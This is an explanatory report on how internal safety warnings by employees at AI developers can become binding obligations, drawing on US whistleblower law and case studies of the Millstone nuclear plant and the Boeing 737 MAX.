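# Whistleblowers and leaks at AI developers: how internal safety warnings become binding obligations

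## How a warning inside a company can become a duty

Whistleblowers at AI developers are current or former workers who report dangers or wrongdoing. Their reports matter most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.

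An internal safety warning binds a company only when someone outside its management gains the power to enforce an obligation. Until then, managers can hear the warning and proceed anyway. Employees have no general right to stop a product launch, and a company may rewrite its own safety policy.

### The terms

*Internal dissent* is an objection to a decision that staff raise with colleagues, managers or the board. A *leak* is an unauthorised release of internal information, usually to the press and often anonymous. A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates both terms. According to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three say they had earlier raised concerns inside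 the company, a form of internal dissent, about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking up about safety. The researchers dispute this.

*Whistleblowing* is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, disclosed how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) notes that he risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements. His account led to a series of federal inquiries. Because he told his story to a newspaper, his whistleblowing was also a leak.

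*Standing* is the right to bring a matter before a court. An employee fired for reporting fraud may have standing to sue over the dismissal, but a stranger who reads about the fraud does not. In a looser sense, a person has standing when their recognised position obliges others to listen, as a board of directors must listen to its head of internal audit.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise or policy that a company can change or drop on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one when the company listed its shares in November 2026. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A *binding obligation* is a duty that a court, a regulator or a contracting party outside the management can enforce. For example, employers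 in California have a duty not to punish an employee for reporting a suspected crime to the police.

### From warning to duty

An insider first has to notice the danger, and may miss it even when everyone acts in good faith. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape detection. Companies also divide work, so a tester who sees an alarming result may not know that a manager has moved the release date forward, and the manager may never have read the result.

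The warning also has to be recorded, because a spoken objection leaves a regulator nothing to examine a year later. Staff may avoid writing their concerns down because they fear reprisals, or may write them in a form that does not last. OpenAI's security officers found that some of the three researchers had switched on disappearing messages for their chats with the outsider. Such messages protect the sender from an employer but also destroy evidence that might later support the sender.

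The record has to reach someone with power over the decision. Inside a company, that often means the managers who made the decision. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and can receive whistleblowers' reports, but he concedes that senior management can capture such a team. The usual obstacle to taking the record outside the company is a contract. A broad non-disclosure agreement can deter an employee even if no court would enforce it. Journalists can publish a warning but cannot order anyone to act on it, so a leak must also reach someone who has that authority.

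For a warning to become a duty, whoever receives it has to act. A government agency needs jurisdiction, staff who understand the evidence, and the willingness to act. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the United States had mostly not required AI developers to run safety tests before release, undergo outside audits or report incidents, so an agency that received a warning might have had no rule to apply. A company's board can act without such a rule, but its order is still the company's own decision, and a later board can reverse it.

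The last step is enforcement, which requires someone with standing to demand compliance, a way to check it, and a penalty that outweighs what the company would gain by disobeying. Even if every earlier step succeeds, an order can fail here if nobody inspects the work or the agreement behind it expires.

### What a written warning can prove

Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or should have known. Fraud generally requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. In a negligence case, the injured party must show that the company could have foreseen the harm. In many US states, a jury can add punitive damages if managers consciously disregarded a danger.

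A dated email that describes the danger and names its recipient is useful evidence on all of these points, because it shows who had the information and how much time remained to act. Courts generally attribute to a company what its managers learn in the course of their work. In a US lawsuit, the other party can demand the email during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company that expects a lawsuit is not allowed to destroy it. Suppose an AI developer tells customers that its model cannot plan a cyberattack, but the executive who approved that statement had received a test report a week earlier that recorded successful attacks. The company will struggle to call the statement an honest mistake.

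The email does not prove that the warning was correct, or even that the manager read it. The company can answer that other experts disagreed, or that it investigated and found nothing. Confidential messages asking a lawyer for legal advice usually stay out of evidence. Managers who understand this also have a reason to discuss warnings by phone instead of in writing.

### Exit and voice

An employee who gets no answer can leave or keep pressing. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. The threat of exit gives weight to a complaint, and loyalty keeps people inside long enough to make one. But exit can also remove the people who would have complained loudest. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers moved their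 freight to lorries. The railway could rely on public money to cover its losses, and its service stayed as bad as before.

A safety researcher faces a similar choice. Resigning ends their access to test results and meetings, and the company can fill the post with someone less worried. It also removes the fear of dismissal, so a former employee can in principle speak more freely than a current one. But a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company, can continue after the job ends, so the employee gives up the job without gaining the freedom to speak. OpenAI's exit agreements caused a public controversy over such clauses in 2024.

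### When ignoring a warning is cheap

A small model shows why managers who are neither stupid nor malicious might disregard a warning. Suppose that a company cares only about its own costs. It will ignore the warning when

p × q × L < C

where p is the chance that the warning becomes public, q is the chance that an authority then acts, L is the company's loss if the authority acts, and C is the cost of the fix.

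In an invented example, the fix costs $20 million and the loss would be $500 million. If p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $5 million, so the company saves $15 million on average by doing nothing. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the expected loss is $75 million, and the fix is much cheaper. The danger is the same in both cases, but the decision changes when p × q reaches 0.04.

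If we start from the lower pair and raise only q, to 0.5, the expected loss is $12.5 million and the warning is still cheap to ignore. Raising only p, to 0.3, makes the expected loss $30 million, which is enough to change the decision. p has the larger effect here because it rises sixfold while q rises only two and a half times, so the example does not show that disclosure matters more than enforcement in general.

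The company can also try to lower p by frightening its staff. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, it would pay for the $20 million fix. If intimidation lowered p to 0.05, its expected loss would drop to $12.5 million, and skipping the fix would save it $7.5 million, minus the cost of the intimidation. In this model, laws against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a report) work by raising the cost of intimidation.

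The model omits a great deal, including any harm to outsiders that nobody makes the company pay for, because L covers only the company's own losses. The American judge Learned Hand used a different comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where he held that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. Hand's formula includes the victims' losses and the chance of the accident, whereas a cost-minimising company considers its own losses and the chance that an authority intervenes. The company may therefore save money by leaving a fault unfixed when Hand would have found it negligent for doing so.

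In practice, p, q and L are also not independent. A leak that gets wide press coverage makes an authority more likely to act. A written warning can raise all three, because it is easier to leak, easier to act on and, if it shows that managers knew, more expensive in court. Customers may leave after a disclosure even if no authority acts. The model also leaves out mistaken warnings, accidents that cost the company money without any disclosure, and managers who would fix a dangerous product at a loss because they think it is right. The manager who saves $20 million this year may also have left before the company has to pay the $500 million.

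### US protections before the AI statutes

Employment in every US state except Montana is "at will", which means that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Dismissed employees therefore have to rely on exceptions to this rule. Courts have created some of them. In California, for example, an employee can sue over a dismissal that violates a public policy based on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. Legislatures have created others by defining protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish someone for making.

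The three general statutes that matter most at AI companies are section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. FindLaw reproduces the text of section 1102.5, OSHA (the federal workplace-safety agency) includes the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower section on its page *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, and JD Supra quotes Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower.

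| Law | Employers | Subject of the report | Recipient | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employers in California, public or private | A suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, legal fees, other remedies |
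| Sarbanes-Oxley | Companies with registered securities or reporting duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and their consolidated subsidiaries | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; other fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages, legal fees |
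| Dodd-Frank | Employers generally | A violation of the securities laws | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |

Bullock and Arnold consider the California statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, even if they are wrong. It also covers employees who refuse to take part in illegal conduct and those whom the employer merely suspects of planning to report. An employee has one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Since January 2024, the law has presumed retaliation if the punishment follows within 90 days of the report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption, as Rosenthal (2023) explains in *New California Law Makes It Easier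 for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims*. The $10,000 civil penalty is small compared with the $7.5 million that silence was worth to the company in the invented example, so most of the deterrence would have to come from lost wages, legal fees and bad publicity.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives an employee 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary does not issue a final decision within 180 days of the filing, the employee can generally take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A company cannot use an employment contract to remove these rights or force such a dispute into private arbitration.

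The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is restricted to public companies, so it now applies differently to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A researcher at Anthropic who reasonably believes that the company has defrauded its shareholders by hiding a model's dangers can therefore tell a supervisor and invoke the Act, but a researcher at OpenAI ordinarily cannot invoke it while that company stays private.

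Dodd-Frank offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 of them since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count in 2025. But an employee who tells the boss before telling the SEC has no Dodd-Frank protection from retaliation at that point. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management, the ABA Journal reports. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover him because he had not gone to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

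All three statutes let employees bring a claim if they are punished for reporting a danger, but none requires the company to remove the danger. The company has that duty only if another law forbids the dangerous conduct.

### Dangers that break no law

Often no such law exists, and then the employee may have no protection either. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety evaluation finds that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards). Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have had any legal recourse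 under the law of mid-2025, because it was so uncertain whether the company had done anything illegal.

Their example is weaker than it could be because it includes a false public statement. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, so the employee might have a case on that ground. The gap is clearer if the company says nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which a developer releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may clearly pose a risk without violating any existing law. Current and former AI staff made the same complaint about whistleblower law in their 2024 "right to warn" letter.

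California recognises some reports about safety, but mainly the safety of workers. A staff notice from CSU Dominguez Hills, a public university in the state, lists unsafe working conditions and practices, "with reference to employee safety or health", among the matters a whistleblower may report. That would cover a technician who breathes toxic fumes in a laboratory, but not obviously a tester who fears that a released model will help someone attack a power grid.

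Confidentiality agreements are strongest when no law has been broken. California's Section 1102.5 prohibits company policies that stop staff from reporting violations, and Sarbanes-Oxley voids waivers of the rights it grants, but neither provision helps an employee who reports a lawful danger. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, and an AI developer could plausibly claim that it covers model designs and unpublished test results.

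The law already protects some American workers who report a danger without identifying a broken law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger, and railway workers may report hazardous safety or security conditions. Bullock and Arnold favour similar protection for AI staff, but acknowledge that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. A court would also have to decide whether an employee's fear was reasonable when experts disagree about the risk, which is harder than checking conduct against a statute. California's legislators accepted some of that difficulty in 2025 when they passed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.

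## Millstone: a nuclear engineer's complaint and the regulator's orders

George Galatis, a senior engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, could check his employer's conduct against a government licence, which AI testers have usually lacked. In the early 1990s he objected to how the company moved used fuel during refuelling at Millstone Unit 1, the oldest of three reactors at a station in Waterford, Connecticut.

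### The fuel and the licence

During refuelling, workers lift used fuel out of the reactor core and lower it into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. A day later, a core still gives off roughly half of one per cent of its full thermal power. Unit 1 could generate 660 megawatts of electricity, which takes about 2,000 megawatts of heat, so its whole core would still have produced around 10 megawatts at that point, and a third of the core about a third of that. Pumps and heat exchangers had to remove this heat from the pool. If they failed, the water would boil sooner with more hot fuel in it. Leaving the fuel in the reactor longer before moving it reduces the heat the pool's cooling system must remove.

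The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had licensed Unit 1 on the basis of the company's Final Safety Analysis Report, a technical account of how the plant would behave in normal operation and in accidents. According to the NRC's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999), the safety report used the words "abnormal" and "emergency" for moving the whole core. Galatis argued that the company's calculations assumed a normal refuelling would move only a third of the core. They also assumed that the fuel would cool in the reactor for a set time before anyone moved it.

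Northeast routinely moved the whole core out of the reactor. The NRC encouraged this practice because fuel that has left the reactor cannot overheat there while crews work on the cooling systems. The dispute was therefore about whether Unit 1's pool could handle the heat, and whether the unit's licence allowed the company to rely on the pool.

### From managers to a petition

Time's March 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*, dates the dispute to March 1992, when Galatis began working on Unit 1 after almost ten years at the company. He took his papers to George Betancourt, another senior engineer, and pressed the matter with managers. Eric DeBarba, the company's vice president of technical services, later told Time that nobody at the company had ever questioned Galatis's honesty or motives.

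Galatis had seen colleagues fare badly. Time reports that Paul Blanch, another engineer, suffered company-wide harassment after he discovered that some of Unit 3's safety instruments did not work properly. A review team appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) later reconstructed the case of a supervisor whose name the agency redacted. He had concluded that a valve at Unit 1 would leak after 22 years without maintenance. He gave management two options: shut the plant until engineers had assessed the valve, or rely on the precise wording of the licence and run until the next refuelling. Colleagues asked him to list the second option first, and he agreed. An outside firm later tested the valve and found its reliability unacceptable, and staff at Unit 1 voted 17 to 1 against the company's earlier position. By then the company had demoted him, and the review team concluded that his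 safety work had contributed to this.

Galatis's own objection did not lead to a formal proposal until July 1995. According to Time, an official named Jenison told DeBarba that he would oppose any attempt to settle the licensing problem through internal paperwork alone. Managers then asked Galatis and Betancourt to help write a request to amend the licence. The request, which Northeast filed on 28 July, included improvements to the cooling system for the first time.

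On 21 August Galatis petitioned the NRC anyway, together with We the People, a group that supported whistleblowers in the nuclear industry. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may ask the NRC to take action against a licence holder. The agency has to answer with reasons, but the petitioner cannot compel it to act.

He and the group alleged that Northeast had knowingly violated Unit 1's licence for about 20 years and had used false statements to obtain earlier amendments. They asked the NRC to suspend the licence until 60 days after the plant complied with it, to revoke it until compliance was complete, and to calculate what the radiation doses outside the plant would be if the pool lost all its water. They also asked the NRC to take enforcement action and reject the new amendment.

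The NRC approved the amendment on 9 November, one day after a public meeting near the plant (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). NRC staff had checked Northeast's heat calculations and inspected the equipment changes. Northeast finished moving the core into the pool on 19 November while inspectors watched. Less than three months after the petition, the company had express permission for the practice Galatis had attacked, with new controls on refueling.

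### What the regulator had overlooked

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, examined why it had not acted sooner and published his findings on 21 December 1995 in "NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate – Millstone Unit 1". The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson (1995), had already summarised them for Senator Joseph Lieberman. Regional staff knew that Northeast emptied the whole core, but said they did not know that this departed from the normal procedure in the safety report. Headquarters staff had chances to evaluate the practice but did not take them. The inspector general found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide anything.

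Sam Gejdenson (1996), a Connecticut member of the U.S. House of Representatives, cited the report as showing that the inspectors stationed at Millstone had received no guidance or briefings specific to the plant. They often assumed that its licence allowed full-core transfers because they had seen them at other plants. That assumption was unreliable elsewhere too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed the industry and found that nine sites with fifteen reactors had to change either their licensing documents or their practices.

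By the time Time published its cover story, the NRC had demanded a sworn account of how Northeast would keep Unit 1 within its licence, begun reviewing ten years of employee complaints, and decided to send a team to inspect the station. *Nuclear Safety Fallout*, Eric Pooley's 1997 follow-up in Time, credited the magazine's report with shaking up the NRC. The dates do not support so large a claim, although national publicity may have made it harder for the agency to settle for a mild response. In March 1996 the NRC sent up to 20 inspectors to four of the company's plants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Watchdog Agency Probes Four New England Plants*.

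### The conditions for restart

All three Millstone reactors were idle by June 1996, when the NRC placed the station in the most serious category of its watch list. Northeast could not restart them until it had shown the NRC that it had effective programmes for finding and correcting faults, and the NRC's commissioners had to authorise each restart. In August the NRC ordered Northeast to hire independent engineers to check that the physical plant matched its design and licence.

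A second order, in October, dealt with the treatment of employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) rested on evidence from the regulator and the company. Workers had brought the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year, which its reviewers took as a sign that the company's complaints system did not work. Northeast's internal studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Its January 1996 study found that management had not carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated and effective way.

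The NRC told the company to establish a *safety-conscious work environment*, where employees can raise concerns with their managers and the regulator without fear of retaliation. In such an environment, managers review each concern promptly, prioritise it by its importance for safety, resolve it properly and tell the employee the result. The NRC had set this expectation for the whole industry in a policy statement of May 1996. At Millstone, the NRC made it part of a binding obligation. Before any reactor restarted, the company had to submit a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, start carrying it out, and pay an outside organisation to oversee the work.

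### What the overseer checked

The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer. Nobody on its team could have been directly involved in the activities they would review. Its contract also barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to favor the company in the hope of future work.

Little Harbor observed how the company handled complaints, reviewed the technical answers that staff received, investigated alleged harassment where necessary and assessed whether the company was treating employees better. At least once a quarter, it reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to respond to every recommendation. An employee who was unwilling to take a concern to the company or the NRC could give it to Little Harbor, which had to forward it to the NRC. Little Harbor had to limit who learned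 the employee's name but could not withhold it from the NRC.

The order had no expiry date, and oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the original problems. In January 1999 Travers, the agency's executive director for operations, recommended ending the oversight (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*). He cited seven months of sustained performance with little involvement by Little Harbor, timely investigations and a substantial drop in allegations to the NRC. A drop in allegations is weak evidence by itself, because frightened employees also keep quiet. But the overwhelming majority of employees said in surveys and interviews that they were willing to raise concerns, which supported the more favourable reading. Travers still acknowledged "some fragility"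 in the programmes, and enforcement was pending in a case of possible retaliation from the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already at work.

The five commissioners accepted his recommendation in March 1999, with Jackson dissenting in part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) gives her reasons: allegations remained a concern, the company was reorganising, and the staff's case for lifting the order relied partly on outside audits that the company had only proposed. She wanted to make those audits compulsory through a modified order or a licence amendment. The majority accepted the company's plan to keep using Little Harbor, so independent audits went from a binding obligation to a voluntary commitment. To keep Little Harbor, the company also had to lift the 12-month ban on further work, and NRC staff did not object.

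### Penalties and guilty pleas

| Date | Outcome | Grounds | Did it concern spent fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | $2.1 million in proposed NRC fines | Poor engineering, uncorrected faults, breaches of technical limits, quality-assurance failures | In part |
| April 1999 | NRC violation notice, no fine | Discrimination against three employees in 1993 and 1995 | Not as a separate ground |
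| May 1999 | NRC violation notice, no fine | Moving fuel too early, unapproved cooling arrangements, inaccurate information | Yes |
| September 1999 | Guilty pleas to 25 felony counts and $10 million in payments | False operator-training records and environmental offences | No |

The 1997 fines were the largest the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ever proposed, according to its *NRC Proposes $2.1 Million in Fines for Violations at Millstone Station* (1997). Some of the violations concerned the pool. When the company modified the pool in 1978 and 1988, it left the return pipes without the half-inch holes meant to stop water from siphoning out. The company discovered the omission in August 1995, the month of the petition. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the agency acknowledged that the violations had not harmed public health, but blamed a "deficient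 safety culture". It added that the fines might have been higher if the reactors had not already been shut for so long.

After the inspector general questioned how Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had handled dismissals at the company, an independent team reviewed three cases and found enough evidence of discrimination in two. *NRC Announces Enforcement Actions for Discrimination at Millstone Based on Independent Review* (1999) explains that the agency waived a fine because the company had since taken extensive corrective action. The agency also issued a violation notice to a former vice president and reprimanded four other managers. In a separate case, the NRC proposed an $88,000 fine after inquiries in 1997 by the company's employee concerns programme and a contractor (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*, 1999).

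Federal prosecutors brought the criminal charges. Northeast Utilities Service Company agreed to plead guilty to violations of the Clean Water Act in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Binding Plea Agreement* (1999). Providence Business News reported in *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* that Northeast Utilities also admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operating licences. Dicus and Miller (1999), speaking for the NRC, dated the false training certifications to 1996. Nuclear Engineering International put the total payment at a record $10 million.

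The shutdowns lasted much longer than an ordinary refuelling. Unit 3 resumed production in July 1998 after more than two years offline. Unit 2 was still closed when the commissioners voted in March 1999, but was running again by September. Unit 1 never restarted, and in July 1998 the company told the NRC that it would close the reactor permanently.

The NRC's final decision on the petition contains no finding about how Northeast treated Galatis, who had not asked for one. The agency announced its discrimination findings without naming the three employees involved, so the announcement does not show whether he was one of them.

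### Was Galatis right?

The NRC answered the last part of the petition in July 1999, almost four years after receiving it. It sided with the company on the central allegation, deciding that the words "abnormal" and "emergency" in the safety report had not committed Northeast to limit how often it moved a full core. The company had told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting in June 1988, and the staff had concluded that Unit 1 could perform such transfers safely.

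The regulator had an interest in that conclusion. If the wording was a binding limit, the regulator's own inspectors had missed violations for years, and other plants might have faced penalties too. But the 1988 meeting makes it hard to argue that the company had concealed the practice altogether.

Galatis's complaints about how the company carried out the transfers were better supported. NRC investigators found that Northeast had moved fuel before the required cooling time had passed, without the proper engineering analysis, and had used unapproved equipment arrangements to help cool the pool. It had also twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about when it began moving fuel. The agency attributed these violations to "careless disregard" of its requirements, which counts as wilful under its enforcement policy but falls short of the knowing misconduct Galatis had alleged.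 It imposed no fine because the company had already corrected the underlying problems.

### Which duties came from the complaint?

The new refuelling controls came from the licence amendment, which Northeast had requested before Galatis filed his petition. His objections inside the company and Jenison's refusal to accept a paperwork solution therefore explain these controls better than the petition or press coverage does. The December 1995 demand for a sworn account followed directly from the petition and the inspector general's investigation of it.

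The link to the restart conditions is less direct. The NRC said its follow-up of the spent fuel issues led "in part" to the discovery of much wider differences between the plant and its design documents. Those differences justified the August order. The October order drew on complaints from many employees over a decade, and on company studies that began before Galatis started work on Unit 1. The NRC might have acted on that record without his petition. But it had already fined the company three times since 1993 for discrimination without ordering outside oversight, which suggests that the petition and the investigation that followed made a difference.

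The NRC treated the permanent closure of Unit 1 as a partial grant of Galatis's request to suspend and revoke its licence. That gives the petition too much credit, since the company itself chose to close the reactor. Galatis contributed even less to the guilty pleas, which concerned false training records and water pollution rather than how the company moved fuel.

### Why the licence mattered

Galatis could point to a mismatch between the safety report and the refuelling records, both of which an inspector could check, so he did not have to persuade the NRC that an accident was likely. The NRC could then demand sworn answers and treat false information as a separate violation. It also had a rule, 10 CFR 50.7, against punishing nuclear workers who raised safety concerns.

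The NRC's greatest leverage was its control over restart. A company may keep earning money while it contests a fine, but Northeast could not sell power from a reactor that the NRC would not let it run. It had to provide evidence that it had fixed the problems, and each delay cost it revenue. Nuclear-style safeguards at AI companies would need to include that power to withhold permission as well as the outside audits.

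However, the licence was of little use while nobody compared it with what happened at the plant. Inspectors worked at Millstone and had access to the safety report, but the NRC did not compare the report with the plant's practice until an employee who knew both made it do so.

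## Boeing: warnings before and after the 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before Boeing can sell it, which gives the agency a power over Boeing much like the one the nuclear regulator had over Millstone. Boeing's staff also warned managers about the 737 MAX, the latest version of its best-selling jet, before the first of two fatal crashes. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

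Much of what the public knows about these warnings comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Some warnings concerned the aircraft's design, including the software that played a central part in both crashes. Others concerned the factory that built the planes, though investigators disagree about whether conditions there contributed to the crashes.

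### The flight-control software

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had recovered. MCAS did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

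In 2012 a Boeing test pilot found that a slow response to an unwanted activation of MCAS could be "catastrophic". In June 2016, nine months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing engineers asked what MCAS would do with false sensor data and whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to address them adequately.

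This dissent stayed inside the company. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's finding because it believed the rules did not require it to. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA risk assessment estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency made its first detailed analysis of MCAS the following month. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

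### The airspeed system that Boeing left out

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who studied past accidents, had wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system already on Boeing's 787. Airliners normally measure their speed through small tubes on the nose, which can fail. Synthetic airspeed estimates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning, wind and angle of attack, so pilots have a second figure.

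Cost and pilot training were both obstacles to adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without time in a simulator. In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot warned in an email that making the system standard would probably jeopardise that goal. An internal document of March 2014 nevertheless recommended it for the 737, as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. Such events had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011.

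In an internal ethics complaint at Boeing, Ewbank alleged that managers twice rejected the system because of cost and training, and that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, rejected it a third time for the same reasons, The Daily Herald reported. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House committee that he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it.

Ewbank resigned in 2015 after managers dismissed his concerns, according to AirInsight's *Insight Monday 22 June 2020* (2020), and returned in 2018. He filed the complaint about seven weeks after the Ethiopian crash, according to a Seattle Times report reposted in the forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* (2019). The complaint came too late to prevent either accident, but he had argued for the system before either crash.

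Boeing told CNN (2019) that it considers employees' complaints thoroughly and protects their confidentiality, so it does not comment on them. According to Gizmodo, the company gave the complaint to the Justice Department, which was conducting a criminal investigation. Ewbank also spoke to the FBI and wrote to the Senate in June 2020, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. He alleged in the letter that a manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

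He believes that synthetic airspeed might have prevented the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure claimed only that, because the system uses angle-of-attack data, its failure could have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor was faulty. The clue would probably have made less difference to the Ethiopian pilots, who had already worked out what was wrong and still could not recover.

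### Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. He knew nothing about the flaws in MCAS. He worried that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass procedures. In June 2018, with 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside, he recommended stopping the production line until the staff caught up.

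| Date | Recipient | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme | Campbell agreed the next morning that quality came before schedule and that staff needed rest |
| 18 July 2018 | Campbell, in person | According to Pierson, Campbell said that the military, which would stop in such conditions, "is not a profit-making organization" |
| 19 July 2018 | Campbell, by email | Campbell said he was already acting, but listed no specific measures |
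| 19 December 2018 | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | A company lawyer discussed the concerns with Pierson on 7 January 2019 |
| 19 February 2019 | All members of the board | None |
| 12 March 2019 | The board again | None |
| After the second crash | The FAA, the accident investigators and the Secretary of Transportation, in seven letters | The FAA interviewed him for three hours, after members of Congress demanded it in December 2019 |

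Pierson testified that quality problems at the factory had risen by more than 30 per cent, and that many involved damaged or poorly tested wiring. He took early retirement in August 2018, and Boeing continued raising production towards 52 aircraft a month. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that the company earned $12 million to $15 million on each one. Stopping the line for a month at that rate would have delayed at least $600 million in profit.

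Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns and had reported back to him. Pierson denies hearing back. Muilenburg acknowledged that Boeing had not changed the production rate when Pierson raised his concerns. Boeing slowed production only after the second crash, and stopped it in January 2020 because about 400 undelivered aircraft were in storage.

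Soon after Pierson's first warnings, Boeing built the two aircraft that later crashed, but the timing does not prove that factory defects caused the accidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the problems he identified had contributed. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash, not one from the Renton line. This does not explain why the original sensor needed replacing.

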